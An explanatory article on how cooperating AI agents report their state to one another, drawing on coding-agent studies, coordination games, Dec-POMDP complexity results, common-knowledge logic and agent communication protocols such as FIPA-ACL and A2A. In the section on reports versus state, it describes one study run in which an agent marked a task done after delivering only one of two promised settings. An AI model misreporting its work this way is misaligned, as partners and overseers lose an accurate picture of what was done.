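# Shared State Reporting and Mutual Interpretability in Multi-Agent AI Coordination

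## What does it mean for AI agents to read one another's state?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that observes, decides and acts over several steps. When a group of agents shares a job, each one sees only part of it. Shared state reporting means that agents tell one another what they know, intend and have done, through messages, status fields or files that all of them can open. Mutual interpretability is how well they can work these things out from the reports or from watching one another. The subject draws on older work in distributed computing and organisation theory. It now matters in practice because developers run agents in large groups. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which used about 10,000 agents.

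### Two agents, one function

Jinja is a Python library for filling in text templates. Its `groupby` function groups the items in a list, such as users by city. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents to each make one change to this function. Agent 1 had to add a setting called `case_sensitive`, which decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities and should be off by default to match a sibling function. Agent 2 had to add a setting called `reverse`, for descending order. Both settings belong in the function's signature, the list of inputs it accepts. Each agent worked on its own branch, a separate copy of the code, and could not see the other's edits before the two copies were due to merge. The agents sent each other ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words.

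Nearly all of those words were about location. Agent 1 announced that it would edit lines 1161–1230, agent 2 replied that it would wait, and agent 1 told it where to insert `reverse`. To avoid a merge conflict, agent 2 put both settings into its own copy, and it reported the signature with `case_sensitive=True` in its status message. The right value was `False`, but neither agent caught the error, and the task failed. The case study is slightly inconsistent about whether agent 1 ever mentioned the default, but agent 2 never confirmed it. Khatua and colleagues think a single message specifying the value would have prevented the failure.

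An agent's state at a given moment is what it knows, aims at and plans, and what it has promised and done. A state report is anything an agent puts out that tells others about its state, such as Agent 2's status message. "I'll wait" was also a commitment, a statement about what an agent will do on which another agent bases its own plan. The pair lacked a shared record of the work in progress, which is a store that both could read and write, such as a task list or a common copy of the code. They did have some conventions, which are common rules for what a signal means, where other rules would have served as well. One example is Python's way of writing a default value after an equals sign. Agent 1 had everything it needed to understand `case_sensitive=True` and to object.

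Coordination is harder to define. Malone and Crowston's 1994 survey, *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, defines it as managing dependencies between activities, so activities that don't depend on each other need no coordination. One common dependency is two activities needing the same limited resource, and the `groupby` signature roughly fits that description. Khatua and colleagues define coordination as the capability to act and communicate in accordance with others. Their definition includes communication, so accepting it partly concedes that agents cannot coordinate without communicating. Malone and Crowston's definition leaves that question open and is therefore better for testing claims about reports, but it also needs to require that the combined result succeed.

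### Getting a report, reading it, acting on it

A report helps an agent only if the agent reads it in time, and sending it doesn't guarantee that. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tracked the messages between pairs of coding agents. Recipients never read about a third of the messages, and read only 21–23% before making their first edit.

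An agent can also receive a report and misinterpret it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off for Bob, who has to guess the animal. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. "Light on" could mean cat or dog, and either rule would earn full marks if both players used it. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, settled on cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, settled on dog, and each justified its own rule as the natural one. Bob saw the light, but the two had no shared convention for what it meant. Researchers call pairing independently made agents cross-play, and pairing an agent with a copy of itself self-play. In self-play, an agent's private habit can pass for a shared convention, as it did for Gemini, which coordinated successfully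 with a copy of itself.

Even when an agent receives a report and understands it as the sender does, it still needs a reason to act on it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave groups of four agents a shared store of named values. The prompts never mentioned that other agents were using it. Two of the agents held halves of one problem. Each had to multiply the digit sum of its own number by the digit sum of a number it never saw. In the run that the paper traces step by step, these two saved their halves as `C_A` and `C_B`, names that appeared in both task texts. Each then found and read the other's entry and submitted the correct answer, 1,326.

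The remaining two agents had unrelated problems about number sequences, and both saved their answers under the name `eighth_term`. One of them opened the entry, found the other's answer of 77, judged it incorrect and submitted its own answer of 52. It was right not to use 77, but its reason was slightly wrong, because 77 was the correct answer to the other agent's problem. Abrahamsson and colleagues still count this read as access across agents, but they add that such access does not amount to coordination in Malone and Crowston's sense.

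Coding agents tend to lack a reason to act on the findings they receive, so an agent may get a relevant finding and still write its code as though it hadn't. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes part of the decision away from the agent. Agents write agreements about interfaces (how one piece of code may call another) into a structured shared record. The software that runs the agents then compares each finished module with the latest agreement and rejects any mismatch it can prove. This gives agents a reason to heed the record even if they wouldn't have thought to consult it.

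### Signalling and listening

How would an observer know whether a report has had any effect? Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, split the question in two. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. An agent shows positive listening if a message from another agent changes its behaviour. Write $\pi$ for the listener's policy (its rule for choosing actions), $o$ for its observation, $m$ for a message and $\mathbf{0}$ for a blank one. Positive listening then requires that, for at least one message,

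$$\lVert \pi(o,\mathbf{0}) - \pi(o,m) \rVert_\tau > 0,$$

where the bars measure the distance between the courses of action the listener could be expected to follow.

One would think that signalling implies listening somewhere, since an agent gains little from messages that nobody heeds. Lowe and colleagues found a case where it does not. They trained pairs of small neural networks on games in which each player picks an action and a table of payoffs fixes the rewards. The tables changed every round, both players could see them, and each player sent the other one symbol before acting. As a gauge of signalling they took speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action $a$:

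$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

This measure is zero when the message carries no information about the action. In the smallest games it was about 0.20 after training, clearly above the level for random messages, and one agent visibly announced its moves.

They then replaced each message with every other possible symbol in turn, which made practically no difference to the receiver's choice in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. They also trained new pairs with every message replaced by a random symbol before delivery, so the listener could never benefit from the messages. Speaker consistency barely changed, at 0.198 compared with 0.202 when the channel was intact.

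The signalling was a by-product of the networks' architecture. The same layers fed both the action and the message, so when those layers learned to group situations by best action, the messages were grouped the same way. With separate networks for the two outputs, speaker consistency dropped to 0.028. The receivers ignored informative messages because they could already get the same information from the payoff tables. A predictor trained to guess the other player's action did about as well without the message as with it.

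The architectural quirk may not carry over to language models, but the redundancy could occur in any system, because a report can be true, timely and well understood and still add nothing to what the receiver could have inferred. Success doesn't prove that a report helped, since agents can sometimes do just as well by following a learned convention without communicating. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, adds that a receiver may ignore messages however informative they are. Testing whether a report matters therefore requires changing or removing it and observing the receiver. Abrahamsson and colleagues did this with language models by giving each agent a private store that looked identical to the shared one. Runs in which both partners reached the right answer fell from 49 in 50 to none, and from 47 in 50 to none when a second researcher rebuilt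 the experiment from a written protocol.

### What an agent can see of another

"Interpretability" is also the name of a separate field, whose researchers study trained neural networks to work out what their internal numbers represent. Lowe and colleagues did a little of this when they fitted simple predictors, known as probes, to the last hidden layer of their networks to find out what information it held. They had access to the networks, whereas the opposing player had only the message and the payoff tables. Mutual interpretability concerns what an agent can work out from a position like that player's. Two networks might read each other easily even if no person understands either one, and a model might send its partner useless messages even if researchers have mapped it in detail. Latent communication, in which one model passes its internal numerical vectors to another instead of text,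 is hard to assign to either subject. The vectors count as state reports because one agent produces them for another to use, but a person cannot simply read them.

A report is also distinct from the state it describes. In another of the runs that Khatua and colleagues collected, an agent promised to add two settings to a piece of code and then marked the task as done. The merged code contained only one of them, and the agent's partner, working on a separate branch, could not check. Direct access to state would have meant seeing the code itself. Mediratta and colleagues vary what an agent can observe of the other's work separately from what messages it can exchange. In the cat-and-dog game, Alice can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal for himself, or she can use the light without losing points, but the light requires a convention for what it means.

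Direct access also has gaps. Finished code shows what an agent has done, but other agents have to infer its plans and can get them wrong. Mediratta and colleagues studied agents that took turns on the same code. The agents overwrote their predecessor's work in 15% of hand-offs when they saw only the current files, and in 30% when they also saw the edit history. The transcripts suggest that agents often compared their predecessor's edits with their own assignment, took them for failed attempts at it, and replaced them.

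### The claim, taken apart

One strong claim is that agents need readable shared state to coordinate, and that no amount of individual ability makes up for its absence. This claim combines assertions that need different evidence.

Whether agents must be able to read one another's state to coordinate depends on what "readable" covers. Malone and Crowston describe workers who share a machine by keeping to preassigned time slots. No worker has to report anything, but the timetable lets each worker know when the others will be at the machine. If "readable" covers only reports made during the work, this example refutes the claim that coordination requires readable state. If it covers any grounds for expecting what others will do, the claim becomes close to true by definition. The version worth testing uses a definition between these two, which covers state that agents can work out from reports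 and actions as the job goes on.

The converse claim is that readability is sufficient for coordination, so if every agent can read the others' state, they will coordinate. The `groupby` failure is not evidence against this, because agent 2's report gave the wrong default and agent 1 could not have learned the right one from it. A fair test has to supply true reports, on time and in a form both sides understand, and then check whether the agents still fail. It must also specify whether readability includes a reason to act. Including one makes the sufficiency claim more plausible but much less informative.

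One claim is that greater ability alone does not remove an agent's need for readable state. Testing this requires a solo baseline, the score of one agent that has all the information and does the whole task, because otherwise a lack of skill can look like a lack of coordination. In tests by Mediratta and colleagues, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent solved 62% of the conflicting pairs of coding tasks, while two working in parallel, unaware of each other, solved 16%. The pair's main problem was evidently not a lack of skill at the task, but the result does not show whether a more skilled pair would close the gap.

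Recent findings differ on whether more capable models coordinate better. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) covers 13 language models in one simulated world and concludes that competence at the base task does not guarantee coordinated progress. Hayler and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen3-14B, took the safe option in the cat-and-dog game, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Chirra and colleagues, however, found that more capable models did better on two cooperative games, and that newer models could beat every specialised method they compared when independently produced strategies played together. Their agents wrote strategies as code and revised them over many trials, whereas the earlier experiments allowed a single attempt. Some of those strategies modelled the partner's responses and formed conventions during play. This could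 mean that more capable agents do not need their partner's state to be readable, or that they can read it from a less complete report.

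## Why does an agent need information about the others at all?

Ability can make up for a missing report only if the agent could have inferred the report's contents. In some tasks the agent can't infer them, and the smallest such task needs only two random bits.

### Two private bits

One agent sees a bit $x_1$ and another sees a bit $x_2$. The bits are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Neither agent sees the other's bit. Each agent must output the XOR of the bits, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The pair succeeds only if both answers are right.

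Suppose first that the agents can agree on a plan beforehand but can't exchange anything once they have seen their bits. If agent 1 sees a 0, the right answer is 0 or 1 depending on $x_2$, and both values of $x_2$ are equally likely. The same goes if it sees a 1. So whatever rule agent 1 uses to choose its answer $y_1$,

$$P(y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2 \mid x_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The two agents can't both be right more often than either one is, so joint success can't exceed 1/2. They reach 1/2 if both always answer 0, because then both are right whenever the bits match. This plan doubles their joint success compared with guessing at random, which would make both right only a quarter of the time.

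Now let each agent send one symbol, A or B, before answering. If they have agreed that A means 0 and B means 1, each can read the other's bit, and joint success rises to 1.

Next, keep the channel but remove the agreement. Each sender uses one of the two possible codes with equal probability, and the reader doesn't know which. When agent 1 receives an A, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(x_2 = 1 \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid x_2 = 1)\,P(x_2 = 1)}{P(A)} = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12}{\tfrac12} = \tfrac12.$$

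The symbol does not help Agent 1, and the ceiling is 1/2 again, even though every message was truthful and arrived intact. The cat-and-dog game has the same problem, with a light in place of the symbol. A longer message would not help. If the agents had agreed to start every message with the symbol for 0, the reader could decode the rest, but that rule is itself a convention.

The bound holds for every rule an agent could use to compute its answer, including rules that would take unlimited computing time. A perfect reasoner would conclude that the odds are even. Reasoning ability can help only if some codes are more likely than others. Suppose each agent uses the code its partner expects with probability $q$, independently of the other. If both assume their partner is using the expected code, they succeed with probability $q^2$, which beats always answering 0 only when $q$ is above about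 0.71.

Agents can also learn the code by playing repeatedly, with new bits each round and the same codes throughout, if they are told after each round whether they succeeded. Without this feedback, repetition doesn't help, because A and B appear equally often under either code. In round one both agents answer 0, so success means their bits matched and failure means they differed. Each agent knows its own bit, so it can work out its partner's and compare that with the symbol it received to learn the code. From round two onwards the pair is always right. Over $n$ rounds the expected success rate is $1 - 1/(2n)$, or 95% for ten rounds.

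### The general model

The two-bit task is a simple case of a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. This is the standard model for agents that share a goal and have different views of the world. "State" here means the state of the world, and not, as elsewhere, what an agent knows and intends. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define the two-agent version by these elements:

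- $S$ is a finite set of states with a fixed start state $s_0$. The two-bit task has a start state, one state for each of the four pairs of bits, and an end state.
- $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the sets of actions open to each agent, here answering 0 or answering 1.
- $P(s, a_1, a_2, s')$ is the probability that the world moves from $s$ to $s'$ when the agents take actions $a_1$ and $a_2$. In the example, the first move leads to each pair of bits with probability 1/4, whatever the agents do.
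- $\Omega_1$ and $\Omega_2$ are the sets of observations each agent can receive, here its own bit.
- $O(s, a_1, a_2, s', o_1, o_2)$ is the probability that the agents then observe $o_1$ and $o_2$.
- $R(s, a_1, a_2, s')$ is one reward that both agents share, here 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise.
- $T$ is the horizon, or number of steps, here two.
- $K$ is a target for the total reward, which turns the search for a good plan into a yes-or-no question.

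A local policy maps the sequence of observations an agent has made so far to an action. A joint policy is one local policy per agent. The question is whether some joint policy has an expected total reward of at least $K$. For the two-bit task without messages, the answer is yes for $K = 1/2$ and no for any higher $K$. With only one agent, the model is a POMDP. If that agent can also see the full state, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP).

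Researchers still use this model for language-model agents. Hayler and colleagues add a written description of the game, the agent's role and its history so far. The language model reads this description and returns an action, so it serves as a local policy. It can use its partner's observations only if they are included in its own observations.

### How hard it is to plan with separate views

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the problem's description. A computer can solve problems in the class P in polynomial time, and those in PSPACE with a polynomial amount of memory. For problems in NP, it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP, so even writing down a solution may take exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard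 as every other problem in it.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that the planning question is P-complete for an MDP and PSPACE-complete for a POMDP. Bernstein and colleagues proved that it is NEXP-complete with two agents. All three results assume a horizon shorter than the number of states. P and NEXP are provably different, so no polynomial-time method can solve every two-agent problem.

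The result holds even when the agents' observations would together reveal the whole state, as in the two-bit task. In an earlier conference paper of the same title (2000), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman had needed three agents to prove that case. Their shorter proof for the general two-agent model makes the source of the difficulty easy to see. They start from the puzzle of whether a set of tile types can cover an $n \times n$ grid when only certain types may sit next to each other and one corner tile is fixed. Because $n$ takes few digits to write, a short description can specify an enormous grid. They turn the puzzle into a task in which two positions are drawn at random, and each agent sees one of them and names a tile for it. The pair loses a point if its answers break a rule, for example by naming different tiles for the same position. The agents can be certain of losing nothing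 only if they have agreed on a complete valid tiling in advance. A single agent that saw both positions would only need to name two tiles that fit together.

*Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) explains that, before the task starts, each agent must also consider what information the others might later have and which policies they would follow.

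Communication removes most of this burden when sending messages carries no penalty. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, added messages to the model, along with a penalty for sending them. They proved that without the penalty, no communication scheme beats having every agent report its full observation at every step. An agent with full reports can work out what its partners would have sent under any other scheme and act accordingly, so the extra information can't lower the best achievable score. Once every agent has all the observations, the team can plan as a single agent whose action combines everyone's actions. The problem then falls from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, the same as for one agent with a partial view.

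The table gives Pynadath and Tambe's results for the other cases. Each problem is complete for the class shown.

| What the agents observe | No messages | Messages at a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P | P | P |
| Only the pooled observations reveal the state | NEXP | NEXP | P |
| Even the pooled observations leave some of it unknown | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
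| No agent observes anything | NP | NP | NP |

Messages make no difference in the top and bottom rows, because there the agents have nothing to tell one another.

When messages do cost something, an agent has to judge whether a report is worth sending. In STEAM, Tambe's earlier teamwork system, an agent that sees the team has reached its goal tells the others if $\tau \cdot C_{mt} > C_c$. Here $\tau$ is the probability that some teammates haven't noticed, $C_{mt}$ is the cost of the resulting confusion, and $C_c$ is the cost of the message. Pynadath and Tambe compared this rule with better-informed decisions and found that it led to unnecessary messages in a significant range of tasks.

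Their theorem about full reporting makes the strong assumptions that every message arrives instantly and correctly, and that all the agents know the model, know that the others know it, and so on. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) shows that if the pooled observations reveal the state and every message carries the same penalty, exchanging plain observations is as good as using any other language. This result also assumes that the agents already share the language. Neither result applies to the two-bit task with unknown codes, where full reporting does not help.

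### What the worst case leaves open

These results rule out a fast method that finds the best joint plan for every task. They don't show that typical tasks are hard, and Goldman and Zilberstein identify some that are easy. Suppose two Mars rovers have to meet at a lander whose position both know. Each rover sees its own location, neither affects the other's movement or observations, and every move carries the same penalty. Then each rover can plan its own shortest route, and the two routes form the best joint plan. A computer can find this plan in polynomial time, and the rovers never need to communicate. With several possible meeting points, the same approach works only if a rover never gains by changing its destination along the way.

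Accepting a slightly worse plan doesn't necessarily make planning easier. Goldman and Zilberstein cite a proof by Rabinovich and colleagues that even approximating the best plan remains in NEXP. If the task has no fixed end, no algorithm can find the best plan in every case, but this is already true for a single agent with a partial view. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) offers a method that comes within any chosen margin of the best plan using finite time and memory, though the time may be impractically long.

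The difficulty of finding the best plan is also separate from how good that plan is. Without messages, the two-bit task has only 16 deterministic joint policies, few enough to check them all, yet the best still fails half the time. In an example from Pynadath and Tambe, switching off all of a team's sensors would make planning easier, reducing its complexity from NEXP to NP, but the team would probably perform worse. The complexity results are therefore weak support for the claim that agents need readable state. The two-bit task is better support because it puts a limit on what any agent can achieve, though only for tasks in which an agent can't infer what its partner knows.

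### Knowing what the other knows

In the two-bit task each agent lacks one fact. Sometimes an agent also needs to know whether its partner has a fact, or whether the partner knows that the agent has it. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, arrange these possibilities in a hierarchy. Near the bottom is distributed knowledge, which a group has if someone who knew everything its members know would know the fact. The two agents have distributed knowledge of the XOR before they exchange any messages. Higher up, everyone knows the fact $\varphi$, written $E\varphi$. Above that, everyone knows that everyone knows it, written $E^2\varphi$, and so on. At the top is common knowledge, which requires every level at once:

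$$C\varphi \equiv E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

Higher levels of knowledge, such as knowing what someone else knows, can affect what people do. Halpern and Moses use a puzzle in which two children, Alice and Bob, have muddy foreheads. Each can see the other's mud but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew, and then repeatedly asks whether either child can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes the second time. Without the announcement, they would have kept saying no, because neither could be sure the other knew there was any mud.

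$E^2$ is enough in that puzzle, but no finite level is enough in the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, and either one loses if he attacks alone. They have no plan to attack unless a message gets through, and they can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn. He won't attack unless he knows that B received the message, so B sends an acknowledgement. But B won't attack unless he knows that the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge it, and so on.

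Halpern and Moses prove that no number of acknowledgements is enough. Suppose a protocol ensures that the generals only ever attack together, and that they don't attack if no messages are delivered. Consider the case in which they attack after the fewest deliveries. Whoever sent the last message to arrive doesn't know that it arrived. If the enemy had captured that messenger, the sender would have had the same information and would still have attacked. The other general would then have had to attack too, so they would have attacked after one fewer delivery, which contradicts the choice of case. So under any such protocol, neither general ever attacks.

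Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge, and a guaranteed joint attack requires every level. Better reasoning doesn't help either, because under the definition Halpern and Moses mainly use, an agent already knows everything that follows from what it has seen, whether or not it could compute it in practice.

Even when a message is sure to arrive, uncertainty about its timing can keep it from becoming common knowledge. Halpern and Moses consider a message that arrives either immediately or after exactly $\varepsilon$ seconds, without a record of when it was sent. Each further round of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another $\varepsilon$ seconds, so the message never becomes common knowledge. It would if delivery always took exactly $\varepsilon$ seconds, or if the agents shared a clock and the message included the time it was sent. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023)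 explains that timing matters because a fact can become common knowledge only if everyone learns at the same moment that it has.

### Most tasks need less

Halpern and Moses explain that real computer systems coordinate routinely because few tasks need a guarantee that agents will act at the same moment. The copies of a distributed database, for example, record a transaction at slightly different times and disagree briefly until all of them have recorded it. For cases like this, they define weaker forms of common knowledge, such as one in which everyone learns a fact within a fixed interval.

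Even if the generals give up simultaneity, no protocol can guarantee that if one attacks, the other will eventually follow, as long as messages can fail to arrive. They have to give up certainty too. Halpern and Moses note that a protocol can make it highly probable that the second general joins in, given suitable assumptions about delivery. For example, A could send three messengers and attack at dawn regardless, while B attacks if at least one of them arrives. If the enemy captures each messenger with probability 1/10, independently of the others, A attacks alone one time in a thousand. A failure rate like that would be acceptable for most jobs that AI agents share, particularly if they can detect a failure and try again.

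More acknowledgements don't necessarily bring agents closer to this kind of confidence. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) discusses the email game, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989. Two players do well if both choose B under the right conditions, but a player who chooses B alone loses more than the pair's success would have earned that player. Their computers automatically acknowledge every message, and each message has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of getting lost. A player who is still waiting for an acknowledgement can explain the silence in two ways. Either the player's own last message got lost, or it arrived and the acknowledgement got lost. The probability of the first explanation is

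$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{2-\varepsilon} > \frac12.$$

So each player thinks the other is probably one message behind. A player who has heard nothing avoids B, so a player who is probably facing such a partner avoids it too, and the same reasoning applies after each further message. The players never choose B, however many messages get through.

Requiring high probability at every level works better. Common belief does this by replacing "everyone knows" with "everyone believes with probability at least $p$" throughout the definition of common knowledge. *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (2020) reports that agents with common belief behave approximately as they would with common knowledge, which isn't true of agents who only have many levels of knowledge. The plan with three messengers meets this standard because A is 99.9% sure that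 B will get the message, B knows this once a messenger arrives, and neither expects an acknowledgement whose absence could raise doubts.

Agents can also have common knowledge from the start. Halpern and Moses cite work by Clark and Marshall on how people acquire it, including by belonging to a community. All licensed drivers, for example, know what a red light means and that other drivers know it too. Similarly, the designers of a computer system can build information into every processor before it joins. For the two-bit agents, that information could be the rule that A means 0.

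## What should a state report contain, and in what format?

Each of the two-bit agents has only one bit to report, so once they share the rule that A means 0, they have nothing left to decide about reporting. An agent that writes software or books travel could report thousands of facts. Pynadath and Tambe proved that reporting everything is the best policy when messages use no resources, but reading each message takes a language model time and computing power, so someone has to choose what goes into a report.

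### When an agent must speak up

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque offered one answer in their 1991 paper *Teamwork*, which set out joint intention theory. An agent working alone can drop a goal as soon as it finds that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. If a member of a team does this without telling its partners, they carry on with work that is no longer useful. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't know the way home, so he and Alice agree to drive in convoy, with Alice in front. If Alice realises that she doesn't know the way either and turns off without telling Bob, he will follow her to the wrong place.

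In their theory, a team has a joint persistent goal to achieve $p$ for some reason $q$ under these conditions:

- The members mutually believe that $p$ is not yet true.
- They mutually believe that they all want $p$ to become true.
- Until they mutually believe that $p$ is true, that it never will be, or that $q$ no longer holds, each member keeps $p$ as a "weak" goal.

An agent with a weak goal is either still pursuing $p$ or has privately concluded that the pursuit is over, in which case it must try to make that conclusion mutually believed. Alice may stop leading the convoy, but she must then try to tell Bob.

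Mutual belief has the same endless levels as common knowledge, and Halpern and Moses proved that agents cannot reach common knowledge over an unreliable channel. The theory avoids this problem by requiring only that an agent try to reach mutual belief. As Milind Tambe explains in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), which introduced STEAM, this commitment doesn't require the agent to send a message. If everyone can see that the goal has been reached, nobody needs to announce it.

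Programmers who put the theory to work had to choose a policy. Pynadath and Tambe describe a 1995 system by Jennings in which an agent announces success as soon as it believes the team has reached its goal. A STEAM agent does so only if the expected cost of confusion exceeds $C_c$, the cost of a message, and it makes the same comparison before a joint activity starts. If $\gamma$ is the probability that some teammates have not committed to the activity and $C_{me}$ is the penalty for starting without them, the agent communicates when

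$$\gamma \cdot C_{me} > C_c.$$

Suppose a helicopter pilot is deciding whether to message the others before attacking. The penalty is 100 for attacking alone and 5 for sending a message. If the pilot thinks there is a 10% chance that the others aren't ready, attacking without checking has an expected penalty of 10, so the pilot should check. If the commander has just given the order over an open radio and the chance is 1%, the expected penalty is 1, so the pilot should attack without checking.

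In one early failure of Tambe's simulated helicopter agents, a scout flew ahead and crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. No rule about sending messages could have prevented this, because the crashed scout could not send any. STEAM therefore also has agents monitor whether their teammates can still do their parts.

Joint intention theory is better at specifying what agents should report when a goal ends than what they should report while working toward it. The two agents that failed to merge their changes to `groupby` both still had an achievable and relevant goal, but one of them needed to know a default value. Malone and Crowston's account of coordination as managing dependencies suggests a broader rule, that an agent should report whatever another agent needs for its work and can't otherwise find out. This rule is harder to automate than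 STEAM's because an agent must know what its partner is relying on.

### One message, field by field

In the early 1990s, researchers on a project funded by the US defence department developed KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, so that programs by different developers could exchange facts and requests. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, followed in 1997 with its own Agent Communication Language, FIPA-ACL. Both languages separate what a sender is doing, such as informing or requesting, from the content of the message. In FIPA-ACL, agent 1 could have told agent 2 about the default like this:

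```
(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name agent-1)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name agent-2))
  :content "default(case_sensitive, false)"
  :language Prolog
  :ontology template-settings
  :conversation-id groupby-merge
  :reply-with msg-7)
```

| Field | What it tells the receiver |
|---|---|
| `inform` | The type of act, known as the performative. This is the only part that FIPA requires in every message. |
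| `sender`, `receiver` | Who is addressing whom. |
| `content` | The claim itself. |
| `language` | The grammar of the content, here the programming language Prolog. |
| `ontology` | The vocabulary that fixes what `default` and `case_sensitive` mean. |
| `conversation-id` | The exchange to which the message belongs. |
| `reply-with` | A label for the receiver to quote in its answer. |

The KQML version would look much the same but begin with `tell`. In both languages, a program that can't interpret the `template-settings` vocabulary can still identify who is informing whom and where to send a reply.

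FIPA also defined what the performative means, in terms of the agents' beliefs. Agent $i$ may inform agent $j$ of a proposition $\varphi$ only if

$$B_i\varphi \wedge \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi \vee \mathit{Uif}_j\varphi).$$

$B_i\varphi$ means that $i$ believes $\varphi$. $\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi$ means that $j$ believes either $\varphi$ or its negation, and $\mathit{Uif}_j\varphi$ means that $j$ leans one way without being sure. So the sender must believe what it reports and must not think that the receiver already has a view. The sender intends the receiver to believe $\varphi$ too ($B_j\varphi$), but the receiver may decline to if it doesn't trust the sender.

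These conditions make the right performative depend on what the sender believes about the receiver. Once agent 2 has written `case_sensitive=True` in its status message, agent 1 knows that agent 2 has a view, and `inform` is no longer allowed. FIPA has a separate performative, `disconfirm`, for telling an agent that something it believes is false. In the formal semantics that Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin later gave KQML, a successful `tell` means only that the receiver knows the sender believes the claim. The receiver need not believe it too.

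### Beliefs that nobody can check

Munindar Singh objected to this approach in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998). A standard is meant to let agents from different developers work together, but developers don't open their programs to one another. If agent 1 sends an `inform` with false content, an outsider can't tell whether it broke the rule by saying something it didn't believe or followed the rule and made a mistake. Some programs may have nothing inside them that counts as a belief. An observer can therefore never prove that an agent broke the standard, and two developers whose agents fail to understand each other can both claim to comply.

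Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. Each commitment has a debtor who owes something, a creditor who is owed it, and a condition that discharges it. If agent 1 sent the message above, it would become answerable to agent 2 for the default being `False`, whatever it privately believed. If it promised to add a setting, it would owe agent 2 that setting. Anyone with the message log and the finished code could check both commitments.

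The objection applies at least as strongly to language models, whose developers can't simply look up what a model believes. But Singh's alternative needs evidence that the creditor can see. In one of Khatua and colleagues' runs, an agent delivered only one of two settings it had promised, and its partner couldn't see the code that would have shown this. By the time a merge exposes a broken commitment, other agents may have built on it. Public commitments make it possible to say who was wrong, but agents also need to report progress along the way so that a partner can adjust its plan in time.

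### Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a current protocol for such progress reports. It governs how one agent, the client, hands a task to another, the server. Google released it in April 2025, and its maintainers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide by Ghumare (2026). A related standard, the Model Context Protocol, connects agents to tools and databases.

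It isn't clear how much developers use A2A. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol and describes production use in supply chains and finance. Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, finds that many frameworks support A2A but usage is still low, and that the most advanced multi-agent systems still run on a single machine. Both accounts may be right, since an organisation can support a protocol without sending much traffic over it.

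A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines these main objects:

- An agent card is a public file that describes an agent's identity, skills, network addresses and login requirements.
- A task is a unit of work with an identifier, a status and, optionally, a history.
- A message is one turn of communication, made of parts that hold text, files or structured data.
- An artifact is an output of the task, such as a document.

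The specification deliberately leaves agents opaque. They cooperate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations", and the client sees only the card, the task and whatever the server sends. This avoids Singh's objection, since A2A has no rules about beliefs. It also suits companies that want to connect agents they can't inspect. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026), engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, explain that their customers may plug in agents whose source code Eon will never see. Eon's assistant uses the skills and sample questions on such an agent's card to decide when to send it a question.

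A drawback of A2A is that it has no standard field for most of an agent's state. Its status describes the task, not what the agent knows, plans to do next or has promised to others, so an agent can report these only in free text or in an extension.

### A booking, from request to ticket

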